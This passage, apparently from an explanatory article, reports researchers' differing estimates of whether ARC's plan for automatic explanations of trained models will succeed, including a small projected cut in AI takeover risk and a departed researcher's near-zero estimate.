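He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which are efficient, automatic explanations of trained models, an extension of the methods to real-world data, and estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. If he includes smaller benefits, he thinks the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

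Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about 0%. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but said that with so much at stake, he would have stayed at ARC if he had thought the chance was any higher. He said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He compared the programme to building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team was laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while another was building the road in New York by working out how to use explanations that nobody yet had.

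Matolcsi did see a decent chance that the work would produce a useful practical technique, much as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler features. He published his near-zero estimate in 2025, before Christiano revised the plan, so it applies to the plan as he knew it when he left. When Christiano described the new plan, Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.
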